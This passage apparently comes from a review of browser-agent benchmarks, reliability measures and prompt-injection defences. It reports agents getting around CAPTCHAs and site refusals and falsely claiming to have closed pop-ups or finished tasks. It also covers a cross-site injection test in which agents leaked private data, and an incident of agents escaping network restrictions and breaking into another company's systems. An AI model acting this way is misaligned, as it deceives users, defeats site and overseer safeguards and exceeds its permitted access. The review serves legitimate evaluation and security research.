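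*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product, planning a trip or preparing a report. The tasks are open-ended. For example, many bags could meet a request for one under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking, and the grader checks the price and the agent's claims against the pages the agent cites. Of the 23 combinations of model and harness tested, the best two were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both in Anthropic's Claude Code, which each passed 54.55% of the tasks.

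Most of these results are for agents that searched and read the web from a command line, without a browser to click in, so EverydayBench is weaker evidence about browser agents than its live web tasks suggest. In a side test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32.0% both with a browser and with search alone. Clicking evidently did not limit its performance, at least on assignments that end in a recommendation or a file.

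The grader scores each part of the work from one to five. To pass, a task needs an overall score of at least 85% and no part below three. Opus 5.5 would pass 85.71% of the tasks if the overall threshold were 75%, and 11.69% if it were 95%. Changing the threshold affects the ranking of the models much less, so EverydayBench is better for comparing agents than for estimating how often one will do acceptable work.

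Most of the points the strongest models lost were for research, often because the page they cited did not fully support their claim. Opus 5.5, asked for newsletter ideas for a bookshop, proposed rewarding readers who brought in subscribers with anything from a public mention to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the public mention. Models also missed needs that the user had not stated. When asked to check the market for a holiday cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, GPT-6 Sol did not look up whether local rules allowed short-term rentals. Cheaper models made these mistakes too, and they more often delivered a file in the wrong format or no file at all.

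### Asking users which agent did better

People can also compare two runs without deciding whether either was a success. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) had users submit their own tasks, and two agents with randomly chosen models attempted each one. The user saw both answers and an animation of each agent's steps, then voted for one agent or a tie. The researchers ranked five models from 109 of these comparisons, using the same kind of statistics as Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots.

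Asking users to compare two agents suits vague requests, for which nobody could write a marking scheme in advance. But it gives no success rate, because a user who thinks both agents failed still has to choose one or call a tie. The ranking is also uncertain, because the 109 contests average only 11 for each pair of models. When new judges looked at 25 of the contests, their majority agreed with the original user in 63.2% of cases. Almost all the disagreement was about ties, and with ties excluded, the majority always picked the same winner as the user.

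DeepSeek R1 ranked first and was the only one of the five models that could not see screenshots. The same study found that R1 regularly misled users by saying it had closed pop-up banners, which it could not see. These confident reports may have won it some votes, though users could also watch what the agent had done. Agents can therefore rank differently by preference votes than by success rate.

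### When a website refuses the agent

In one ClawBench task, GLM-5 had to apply for a flat in Toronto on the property site Zillow. The site asked the visitor to press and hold a button to prove it was human. The agent recognised the check, failed to get past it and went to another property site, but did not apply for anything there either. ClawBench recorded a failure. Many testers would have left the task out, which would have raised the agent's score.

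| Test | Which sites it leaves out | What happens when a site blocks the agent |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Sites known to show CAPTCHAs | Three published evaluations count a failure; eight don't say |
| Emergence WebVoyager | None beyond WebVoyager's choice | A person may solve the CAPTCHA, or the tester may retry |
| Online-Mind2Web | Sites with strong bot protection | Browser Use counts unavailable sites among its failures |
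| ClawBench | Tasks that require a phone code or identity check | The run normally fails |
| BrowserArena | None, since users choose the tasks | The user judges what each agent managed to do |

Leaving blocked sites out of a test changes which activities it covers. Zhang and colleagues looked at 40 tasks that every model failed and found blocks on Zillow, Instacart, Indeed, ZipRecruiter and the car-rental site Sixt. A test without those sites would measure much less of how agents handle groceries, job applications and travel. Scores could even rise as more websites block agents, because failures on those sites would no longer count.

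Blocking accounts for only a minority of ClawBench failures, however. Bot defences appeared in eight of the 26 failures examined (31%). At that rate, they would have affected about 31 of the 102 tasks that Sonnet failed. Even if Sonnet had completed all of those without the blocks, its success rate would have risen only from 33% to about 54%. This is a rough estimate because the sample is small.

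Whether a blocked task should count as a failure depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding whether to give an agent their job search needs blocked tasks counted as failures, because the applications were not sent. Blocked tasks add noise to a comparison of two models, since sites such as Amazon show CAPTCHAs only some of the time and treat visitors from different countries differently. A test could serve both purposes by reporting one success rate for all tasks and another for tasks where the agent was not blocked. None of the headline scores above is reported with both rates.

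Agents can also raise their scores by getting around a website's refusal to give them access. In *Odysseys*, Opus 4.6 sometimes opened an archived copy of a page when the live site denied access. Anupam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini tried more ways past CAPTCHAs than the other models. Akkil and colleagues consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs. If a test rewards any completed task, a higher score may mean that an agent is better at using websites or that it is better at disguising itself.

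### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.4 scored 93% on Online-Mind2Web, according to OpenAI, but 33.5% on Odysseys and 6.5% on ClawBench. The model's age can't explain these gaps, since all three scores are for the same model. Age does matter when comparing tests from different years. Operator, which scored 68.6%, is an agent from 2025, ClawBench tested models from early 2026, and only EverydayBench includes any of the models that recently scored 98% on office tasks in a controlled test.

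Agents succeed much less often on longer tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 80.0% of the easy tasks in Odysseys and 3.7% of the hard ones, with the same harness and grader. Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern on single websites. The average success rate of the six agents they tested fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard. A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake fails the task if the grader requires everything to be right.

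Long tasks and strict grading can produce low scores even without live websites. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page describes OSWorld 2.0, a test of 108 long tasks in desktop programs and on 31 websites run by the testers. The best model, Claude Opus 5, fully completed 44.33% of the tasks and scored 77.67% with partial credit. The difference between scores of 98% on office files and 33% on live sites is therefore a poor measure of how much harder real websites are. The office test gave partial credit for tasks in three familiar programs, while ClawBench gave none and used a different site for almost every task. Nobody has yet run the same tasks, with the same agent and grader, on a live site and an exact copy of it.

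Scores also depend on the harness and on when the work is graded. In EverydayBench, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 12.99% of the tasks with one harness and 32.47% with another. Huang and colleagues also saved one full set of finished work and graded it again 30 days later, when prices and other details on the cited pages had changed. The average score fell from 68.98% to 61.42%.

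## Repeated runs and deliberately broken pages

An agent with an average success rate of 80% may complete the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time and always fail the other 20, or it may have an 80% chance of completing each task. A user can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but must check the second agent's work every time. A single run of each task can't distinguish the two. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that researchers often report only an average, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they made.

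### At least once and every time

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent (the result of one doesn't change the chances of another), then it succeeds on all k runs with probability p^k. It fails on all of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.8 and three runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, but the chance of three successes is 0.8³, or 51.2%.

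Researchers call these measures pass@k (at least one success) and pass^k (success every time). Pass@k suits a user who can easily recognise a good result and try again without losing anything, and also an attacker, who may need only one success. Pass^k suits someone who has an agent book the same hotel every month and doesn't want to check each booking.

The formulas assume that every task is equally hard for the agent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, the predecessor of the desktop and web test OSWorld 2.0. The agent succeeded every time on about 36% of the tasks, only some of the time on about 42%, and never on about 22%. In a separate set of runs, its average success rate was 57.6%. If that had been its chance on every task, it would have succeeded all ten times on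 only 0.4% of the tasks and failed all ten times on almost none. Some tasks are therefore reliably easy for this agent and others reliably too hard, like the office-task items that some models got wrong on every attempt.

Two agents that complete the same share of tasks at least once can also differ in consistency. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives agents incomplete or ambiguous instructions. In one of its conditions, two models each completed 49.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs. GLM-5.3 completed 31.3% of the tasks in all three runs, while the other model, listed as GPT-Sol, completed 25.5%.

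*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests each type of task in ten versions with different records and values, rather than repeating the same task. One web agent succeeded on 72.7% of the versions, but it handled all ten versions for only 15.6% of the task types. With a different underlying model, it succeeded on 77.9% of the versions and handled all ten for 48.4% of the task types. The success rates differ by only about five points, but the second model handled all ten versions for about three times as many task types, which matters to a company that wants to hand over a whole type of work.

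### How errors add up over a long task

The same arithmetic applies within a single run. If a task takes N steps, each step is right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the chance falls below half at 69 steps. To succeed on 90% of 50-step tasks, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

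This calculation is only a baseline, because real agents can recover from mistakes. An agent that opens the hotel's calendar at April instead of March can go back, so its success rate may be higher than p^N. Mistakes are also not independent. If they cluster in a few runs, more runs are free of them, which also raises the success rate. But if a long record of earlier steps makes later mistakes more likely, the success rate can fall below the baseline.

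A more general formula lets the error rate change from step to step. Let λ_t be the chance that the run fails permanently at step t, given that it has not already failed. The chance of getting through N steps is then (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_N), and p^N is the special case where every λ_t equals 1 − p. Earlier mistakes seem to affect later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a GPT-4 coding agent whose program edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

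Even within one study, results fall both above and below the baseline. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tests agents on tasks of different lengths. The model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks and 22.2% of the long ones. If a long task were like four short ones in a row, the model should have completed 0.758^4, or 33.0%, of the long tasks. The average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the roughly 34% that the same calculation gives.

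In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the work would take a person. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 80% of 19-minute tasks. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, of which half carry no risk of failure and half carry a 50% risk in each hour. About 25 of the 100 tasks fail in the first hour. In the second hour, about 12 of the remaining 75 fail, because a larger share of the remaining tasks are safe. The failure rate falls from 25% to about 17%, although no task has become safer. A user therefore can't assume that an agent needs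 less checking once it is well into a long task.

### Why a repeated task can fail

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, which is an obvious possible cause of inconsistent results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three small models and ran each task three times. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three models still completed some tasks in one run and failed them in another.

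Cosmetic changes to the screen can also make an agent less consistent. With these changes, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed every time fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Kimi 2.5 hardly changed, but it was already much less consistent.

Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers rewrote each task to state what the grading program would check, and the share that GPT-5 completed every time rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3% and Kimi's from 35.7% to 38.2%. In another experiment, a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failure and allowed up to five more tries. All three models then reached between 63% and 71%. These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would see, since the simulated user had access to the grading results. But real users know which hotel and dates they want, so an agent that asks about unclear requests could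 get some of the same benefit.

Giving the agent a plan based on its earlier runs had mixed results. After two rounds, GPT-5's score rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, while Claude's was slightly below where it had started.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates alone can't show whether an agent is fit for important work. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them in twelve ways, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

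| Dimension | Question | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way under the same conditions? | Variation over five runs in outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and cost or time |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Success rate with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, as a share of the normal rate |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate whether it has succeeded? | Match between confidence and success rate; higher confidence for successes than for failures; a combined score |
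| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without violations; severity of the violations |

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. For a single task, the value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For predictability, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded after each task, and the combined score penalises the squared difference between that rating and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is 90% confident it succeeded at a task it failed receives a penalty of 0.81.

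The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks came from GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and the other from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Both benchmarks test tool-using agents in general and don't focus on operating websites.

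Reliability rose much less than accuracy over those two years, improving moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence matched their success rates better. But outcome consistency remained low, and on GAIA the models became no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Most models handled faulty tools well but were sensitive to the wording of the request, so an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" and fail on "end my plan". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

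Part of the lag comes from how the study defines consistency. If a model improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Agents may therefore still be getting better at succeeding every time, even when the reliability score is flat.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured repeated success directly by having each model attempt every task three times. It tests general tool-using agents, and its tasks include 161 workflow tasks with simulated services such as email, calendars and customer databases.

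| Model | At least one success in three | Success in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% |

Both newer models succeed every time on more tasks than their predecessors, but their consistent success rose by only 2.7 to 4.4 points, while their peak success rose by 8.5 to 10.5. This gap supports the main finding of Rabanser and colleagues, using a measure that gives no credit for consistent failure.

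### Faults in an agent's tools

Ye and colleagues also made the simulated services unreliable. Depending on the setting, each call an agent made to a service had a 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% chance of a fault. Of the faults, 35% were messages that the agent had sent too many requests, 35% were internal server errors, and 30% were delays of two to four seconds. At the highest setting, about 42% of calls returned an error and another 18% were slow.

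The three models in this experiment still completed nearly as many tasks at least once, but the share they completed in every run fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best. Between the lowest and highest settings, the share of tasks it completed at least once fell from about 81% to 77%, while the share it completed in all three runs fell from 70.8% to 56.5%. Additional models showed the same pattern, with average drops of 3.1 points in tasks completed at least once and 9.3 points in tasks completed in every run.

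The formulas for repeated runs explain much of this. If faults lower the chance of success on a task from 90% to 75%, the chance of at least one success in three attempts falls only from 99.9% to 98.4%, but the chance of all three succeeding falls from 72.9% to 42.2%. A test that reports only the best of several attempts would show little of the faults' effect.

The scoring probably exaggerates the fall somewhat, because faults can turn a pass into a failure even when the finished work is equally good. A run needs a score of 0.75 to pass, and recovery from faults contributes up to 0.2. A run with no faults gets the full 0.2 and can pass with about 69% of the task complete, while a run that recovers from none of its faults needs about 94%.

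### Broken and altered web pages

Two other studies change what appears in a web agent's browser. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) placed a proxy, a program that passes on web traffic and can change it, between agents and three existing tests. The proxy could replace a normal page with an error without changing the agent or the website. All the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives their success rates.

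| Test | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, with advice to reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

People usually reload the page when they meet such an error, but the agents often declared the task impossible. With network errors, the average WebArena run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2. On WebVoyager, the agent's software sent it to Google when something went wrong, which limited the damage from a server error on one site but did not help when the connection itself seemed to be down. Adding one instruction to reload the page repaired almost all the damage on WebVoyager, about 40% of it on WebArena and none on REAL.

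When the scripts that make a page's buttons work loaded slowly, agents succeeded less often on WebArena and REAL, but it made almost no difference on WebVoyager's live sites. Kara and colleagues also added a fake-prize pop-up to REAL's 112 tasks, and GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of them.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across ten websites built for the study. Each task was run on a clean version of the site and on six altered ones. A program checked several milestones in each task, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form. The percentages below are average shares of milestones passed, so they are not comparable with the success rates in *WAREX*.

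| Version of the site | Milestones passed |
|---|---|
| Clean | 54.3% |
| Clutter and decoy elements in the page's code | 49.8% |
| Clicks and text entries that fail at random, 35% of the time | 46.1% |
| Resized, rotated or moved page elements | 45.8% |
| Disruptive pop-ups | 43.0% |
| Some controls need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% |
| Some controls need a double click, with no explanation | 26.2% |

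The human testers, all computer science graduate students, passed every milestone on every version. They averaged seven steps on the clean sites and no more than about ten on any of the altered ones, so the altered tasks were still possible and not very long. The models often repeated the same ineffective click until they ran out of steps.

The double-click result is good evidence that these models relied on assumptions about how websites work and adapted slowly when a site worked differently. It is weaker evidence about everyday browsing, where few buttons need a double click. The random failures and pop-ups are closer to what users encounter, and they lowered the agents' scores by 8 to 11 points.

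Agents also falsely reported completing tasks more often on the altered sites. When some controls required a double click, agents reported completing up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had. They made false reports on the clean sites and in the office tasks too.

The studies disagree about how much technical faults matter. Most of the models tested by Rabanser and colleagues kept nearly all their accuracy when one tool call in five was faulty, but in *WAREX*, network errors cut the success rate by at least 70% on all three tests. The age of GPT-4o probably explains part of the difference, and some harnesses also handle errors before the model has to. In *StressWeb*, random action failures reduced the normal score by about 15%. None of the three studies tested Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models, which may recover better.

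### Tracing a failure to its cause

A trace is a step-by-step record of a run, including the pages the agent saw and the actions it took. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) uses traces to find out why agents give answers that look complete but are wrong. The researchers trained a small model to search the web and read pages, then tested it on 150 questions that each required several pieces of information. Training raised the share of questions answered from 50.7% to 96.0% in the best version, but the share answered fully correctly rose only from 22.0% to 33.3%, so 94 of that version's 144 answers were at least partly wrong.

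Stopping too early was the most common cause of failure the researchers identified, appearing in 39% of the runs without a fully correct answer. When asked to list animated series in the Angry Birds franchise, the agent found two of the seven and stopped after seven of its 16 allowed rounds, so more time would not have helped. The training gave partial credit and rewarded well-formed answers, which may have taught the model to stop at an incomplete list.

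In 25% of these runs, the agent got stuck in a search loop, repeating nearly the same query without learning anything new. A related version of the agent looked for the editors of a computer science journal and kept getting a page it had already read. The job titles in the information it had found were slightly different from those in the question, and the agent did not recognise the information as relevant.

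In another 18%, the agent lost evidence it had already found, though some runs had more than one problem. In one run, another version of the agent found different submission deadlines for the eight parts of a 2002 conference, then gave 21 October 2001 as the deadline for all of them. A grader that saw only the answer might conclude the agent had failed to find the dates. These agents read pages as text and used small models, so the percentages may not apply to leading browser agents.

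Ye and colleagues had a language model assign one cause to each of 648 cases in which a larger group of models failed a workflow task in all three runs. The agents acted without reading the available data in 21.9% of cases, chose the wrong value, such as the wrong recipient, in 17.6%, and stopped early in 14.2%. They chose an unsuitable tool in only 2.5%, so teaching them which tools to use would prevent few of these failures. Some failures probably had several causes.

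A trace can also show that the model chose correctly but the harness carried out the choice badly. Han discovered WebFovea's misplaced clicks by examining 1,312 clicks. None had landed in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen, which is very unlikely if an agent is clicking buttons all over the page. A test image with six markers confirmed that the model saw a shrunken screen. After the correction, clicks that had missed their targets by 122 to 189 pixels landed within five pixels of them.

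Other faults left even fewer signs. In 22% of its typing actions, the model signalled, as instructed, that the harness should press Enter, but the harness never did. Some drop-down menus opened outside the area the screenshot captured, and the model clicked one nine times before giving up. In another task, a click inside an embedded frame worked, but the harness reported no change and the model abandoned the right approach.

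Han's official score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100 over four submissions with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. About seven of the first ten points came from finishing more tasks within the time limit, not from better actions. Some of the gain may also be chance, because scores on live sites vary from run to run.

The model itself was sometimes the cause of failure. Han added a message to the model for when an action had changed nothing on the page, and tested this on ten tasks in which the agent had been repeating itself. The model's written reasoning referred to the messages, but it kept repeating the same actions, and all ten tasks still failed. Han therefore made the harness limit how often the agent could use certain actions.

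## Arguments about why browser agents are hard to secure

Better models and harnesses can fix many of an agent's ordinary mistakes. Many security specialists expect prompt injection to last longer, because it exploits the way language models read text. Their argument has four premises:

1. The model receives the user's instructions and the page's content in one stream.
2. Nothing guarantees that the model will keep the two apart.
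3. The agent reads material that strangers wrote.
4. The agent acts with the user's authority.

If all four hold, anyone who can put text on a page has some chance of using the user's accounts. The guest who wrote the hotel review can't open the user's email directly, but might get the agent to do it. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using another person's authority. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a paper on human control of agents, describes agentic browsers as a textbook case.

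### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text. The database then treats the text as a value to look up, even if it contains SQL.

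That solution depends on SQL's strict grammar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that natural language has no such grammar and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A developer can put labels around a page's content to mark it as untrusted, but the model still has to interpret the labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore considers them useful but not a hard security boundary.

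The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, took the same view on 8 December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C concluded that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. The advice is to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to consider not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

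Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove that no complete solution exists inside such a model. Suppose that half of a set of texts come from a trusted source and half from an untrusted one, and a checker must tell them apart from the numbers that represent them inside the model. The lowest possible error rate is

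½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 if the distributions never overlap. If TV is 0.98, even the best checker is wrong 1% of the time. The second part of the proof is that training covers a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can choose from an unlimited number of others. Nothing in the training guarantees how the model will respond to those.

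The theorem rules out a guarantee of security but doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed. The two small models that Pant and colleagues tested refused all five of their injections. The proof also assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's later layers, after the model has taken context into account. It shows that a model's security decisions can't always stay the same when only the wording changes, which is slightly different from showing that the model can't be safe from injection. For example, a model could ignore one version of an injection and ask the user about another without harming anyone.

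### Which premises can be removed

Designers could weaken the first premise by processing trusted and untrusted text separately, or by permanently marking every token with its origin, as an early method called ASIDE does. But even perfect separation would not make an agent safe, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations. An agent often has to follow instructions it finds on a page. If the hotel's website tells guests to cancel breakfast before changing their dates, a useful agent cancels breakfast first. False data can also cause harm without any instruction, for example if a page shows the wrong bank account for a deposit.

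The second premise supports only the claim that nobody can guarantee safety. A model that confused instructions with data once in a million pages would still satisfy the premise, but most users might accept the risk. Much of the dispute is about how close developers can get to that error rate.

Restricting an agent to reputable websites only partly weakens the third premise, because those sites also carry reviews, advertisements and messages from strangers. A company could weaken it more by confining the agent to internal pages that only a few employees can edit, but the agent then couldn't do tasks that require outside websites, such as booking a hotel.

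Removing the fourth premise limits the damage most directly. OpenAI advised Atlas users to work in logged-out mode whenever a task didn't need an account. A logged-out agent can compare hotel prices but can't change the date of an existing booking. David C recommends a more flexible rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading a guest's review, the agent could do only what that guest could do. This would stop the attack, but it would also stop the date change if the review appeared on the same page as the booking.

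### The case for tolerating some attacks

Developers of browser agents mostly accept that they can't guarantee security. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. OpenAI was selling a browser agent at the time, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) wrote for Google's browser security team that exposure to web content makes the planning model "inherently vulnerable".

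The developers draw a different conclusion from this than the NCSC does. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will fool the worker with lies, but the company can tolerate this because it can limit the size of refunds and have other systems flag suspicious messages. Banks and shops limit the damage from fraud and phishing in much the same way.

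On this view, defences should be judged by the expected loss, which is the number of attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the average damage when one does. If training stops 90% of attacks, a detector stops 90% of the rest, and limited permissions cut the damage from those that remain by 90%, the expected loss falls by 99.9%, so none of the three defences has to be perfect. Developers can also find new attacks themselves, train the agent against them and send every user an update. The attack success rates that Anthropic publishes have fallen, and OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist manipulation better than a person does.

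The calculation assumes that the defences fail independently, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers combined text that fools the model with text that fools its guard. The comparison with staff is also imperfect, because a fraudster has to deceive each employee separately, whereas millions of people may use the same agent, and an attacker can practise on a private copy. If 0.1% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000). A shared agent also lets the developer protect everyone with one update, so the damage depends partly on whether attackers or developers find a weakness first.

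### Defences in the model and around it

Trained resistance makes the model less likely to mistake page content for instructions. It barely inconveniences the user, because the agent works as before and doesn't ask extra questions. It also adapts to context better than a fixed rule can. But it's unclear how well it protects against wordings the developer didn't anticipate, and users can't inspect it.

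An injection detector tries to recognise malicious text before the agent acts on it. OpenAI argues that when attackers write ordinary-looking business messages instead of obvious commands, this is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* measured error rates on five kinds of page, using 100 poisoned and 100 clean pages of each kind. The table gives the lowest and highest rates.

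| Detector | Poisoned pages missed | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

A user who visits 100 clean pages would get at least six false alarms from WebSentinel, and probably more. Error rates in ordinary use may differ, because the clean pages came from the real web while most of the benchmark's poisoned pages are synthetic. A developer can make a detector less disruptive by using it to block particular actions instead of whole pages. Chrome's detector, for example, runs alongside the planning model and stops actions it attributes to malicious content.

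Site permissions limit what the agent can read and where it can act. In a design Parker describes, a separate component that never sees page content decides which websites are relevant to a task. The agent can only read some of these sites, but can also click and type on others. In the hotel task, it would have no access to the user's email. Chrome also hides embedded content from unrelated sites, such as advertisements, which removes some of the text written by strangers as well as some of the agent's authority. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act, because Google wanted to see how often the restrictions would obstruct real tasks. Site permissions can't stop an attack that stays within an approved site, such as a review that persuades the agent to cancel the booking.

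Another defence separates planning from untrusted content. In CaMeL, a research system from Google and ETH Zurich, a model plans the task from the user's request, and an ordinary program carries out the plan under fixed rules. Page content can then supply a price or a date but can't add a new step. This suits predictable tasks better than browsing, where an agent may not know the next step until it sees the page. Chrome uses a compromise, in which the planning model reads the page but a second model approves or rejects each action. The second model sees only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. If the user asked to change the date of a booking, the second model would probably reject an attempt to open the user's email, but it might approve a click on a button with an innocent label that cancels the booking.

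*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and put the decisive checks outside it. Such checks can also fail, because they protect the user only if they cover every route to what they guard. The paper describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, with no outside attacker directing them, escaped their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were running in internal tests with some safeguards off.

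### Extending the same-origin policy to agents

The same paper reviews eleven attacks on AI agents and finds that inadequate control of information flow contributed to all of them. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* introduced SOPGuard, the most developed proposal for controlling information flow in browsers, in June 2026. Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington had already suggested that agents could bypass the same-origin policy.

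The researchers first measured the problem on simulated websites. The user has the agent handle private information on one site, such as an email account or a pharmacy, and then asks it to do a harmless task on another, such as replying to a post. The second site contains instructions to enter the private information there. A run counts as a violation only if the agent copies exactly the information the attacker wanted.

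ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5 did so in 99 of 150 runs. Perplexity's Comet did so in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both browsers had only three runs for each pair of site types, so the totals are more reliable than the results for any one pair. The agent had already read the private information when it encountered the attack, so the test removed one obstacle that a real attacker might face.

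Some leaks happened without an attacker. When one website embedded a page from another and the user asked for a summary of everything visible, the open-source browser BrowserOS typed private information from the embedded page into the outer site every time. In tests where it visited the two sites separately and neither contained an injection, it leaked nothing. The first result is therefore stronger evidence about embedded pages than about ordinary browsing.

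SOPGuard adds five steps to BrowserOS:

1. It keeps a database of the information that the agent has read.
2. It labels each item with the origin of the page it came from.
3. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, the summary inherits the labels of the items that went into it.
4. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
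5. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and asks the user to approve or deny it.

If the agent tried to enter the user's latest email on a website named in the hotel review, the email's text would carry the email site's label and the user would get a warning. The user could approve a legitimate transfer, such as sending the new hotel dates to a friend.

The third step is the hardest because a language model mixes everything in its context. A cautious system would give each new text the labels of everything the agent has read, but after a few websites, nearly every action would trigger a warning. SOPGuard instead prompts the model to identify which items it used. With two to ten origins, the labels chosen by GPT-5.4 and o3 had an average overlap of at least 0.955 with those chosen by people, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

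SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero in the main tests, with little effect on usefulness. On Mind2Web, REAL and a hard version of WebArena, success rates with and without SOPGuard differed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant over five runs. Agents completed all 100 harmless tasks involving several origins with or without it. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer with SOPGuard, and its extra model calls added to the cost.

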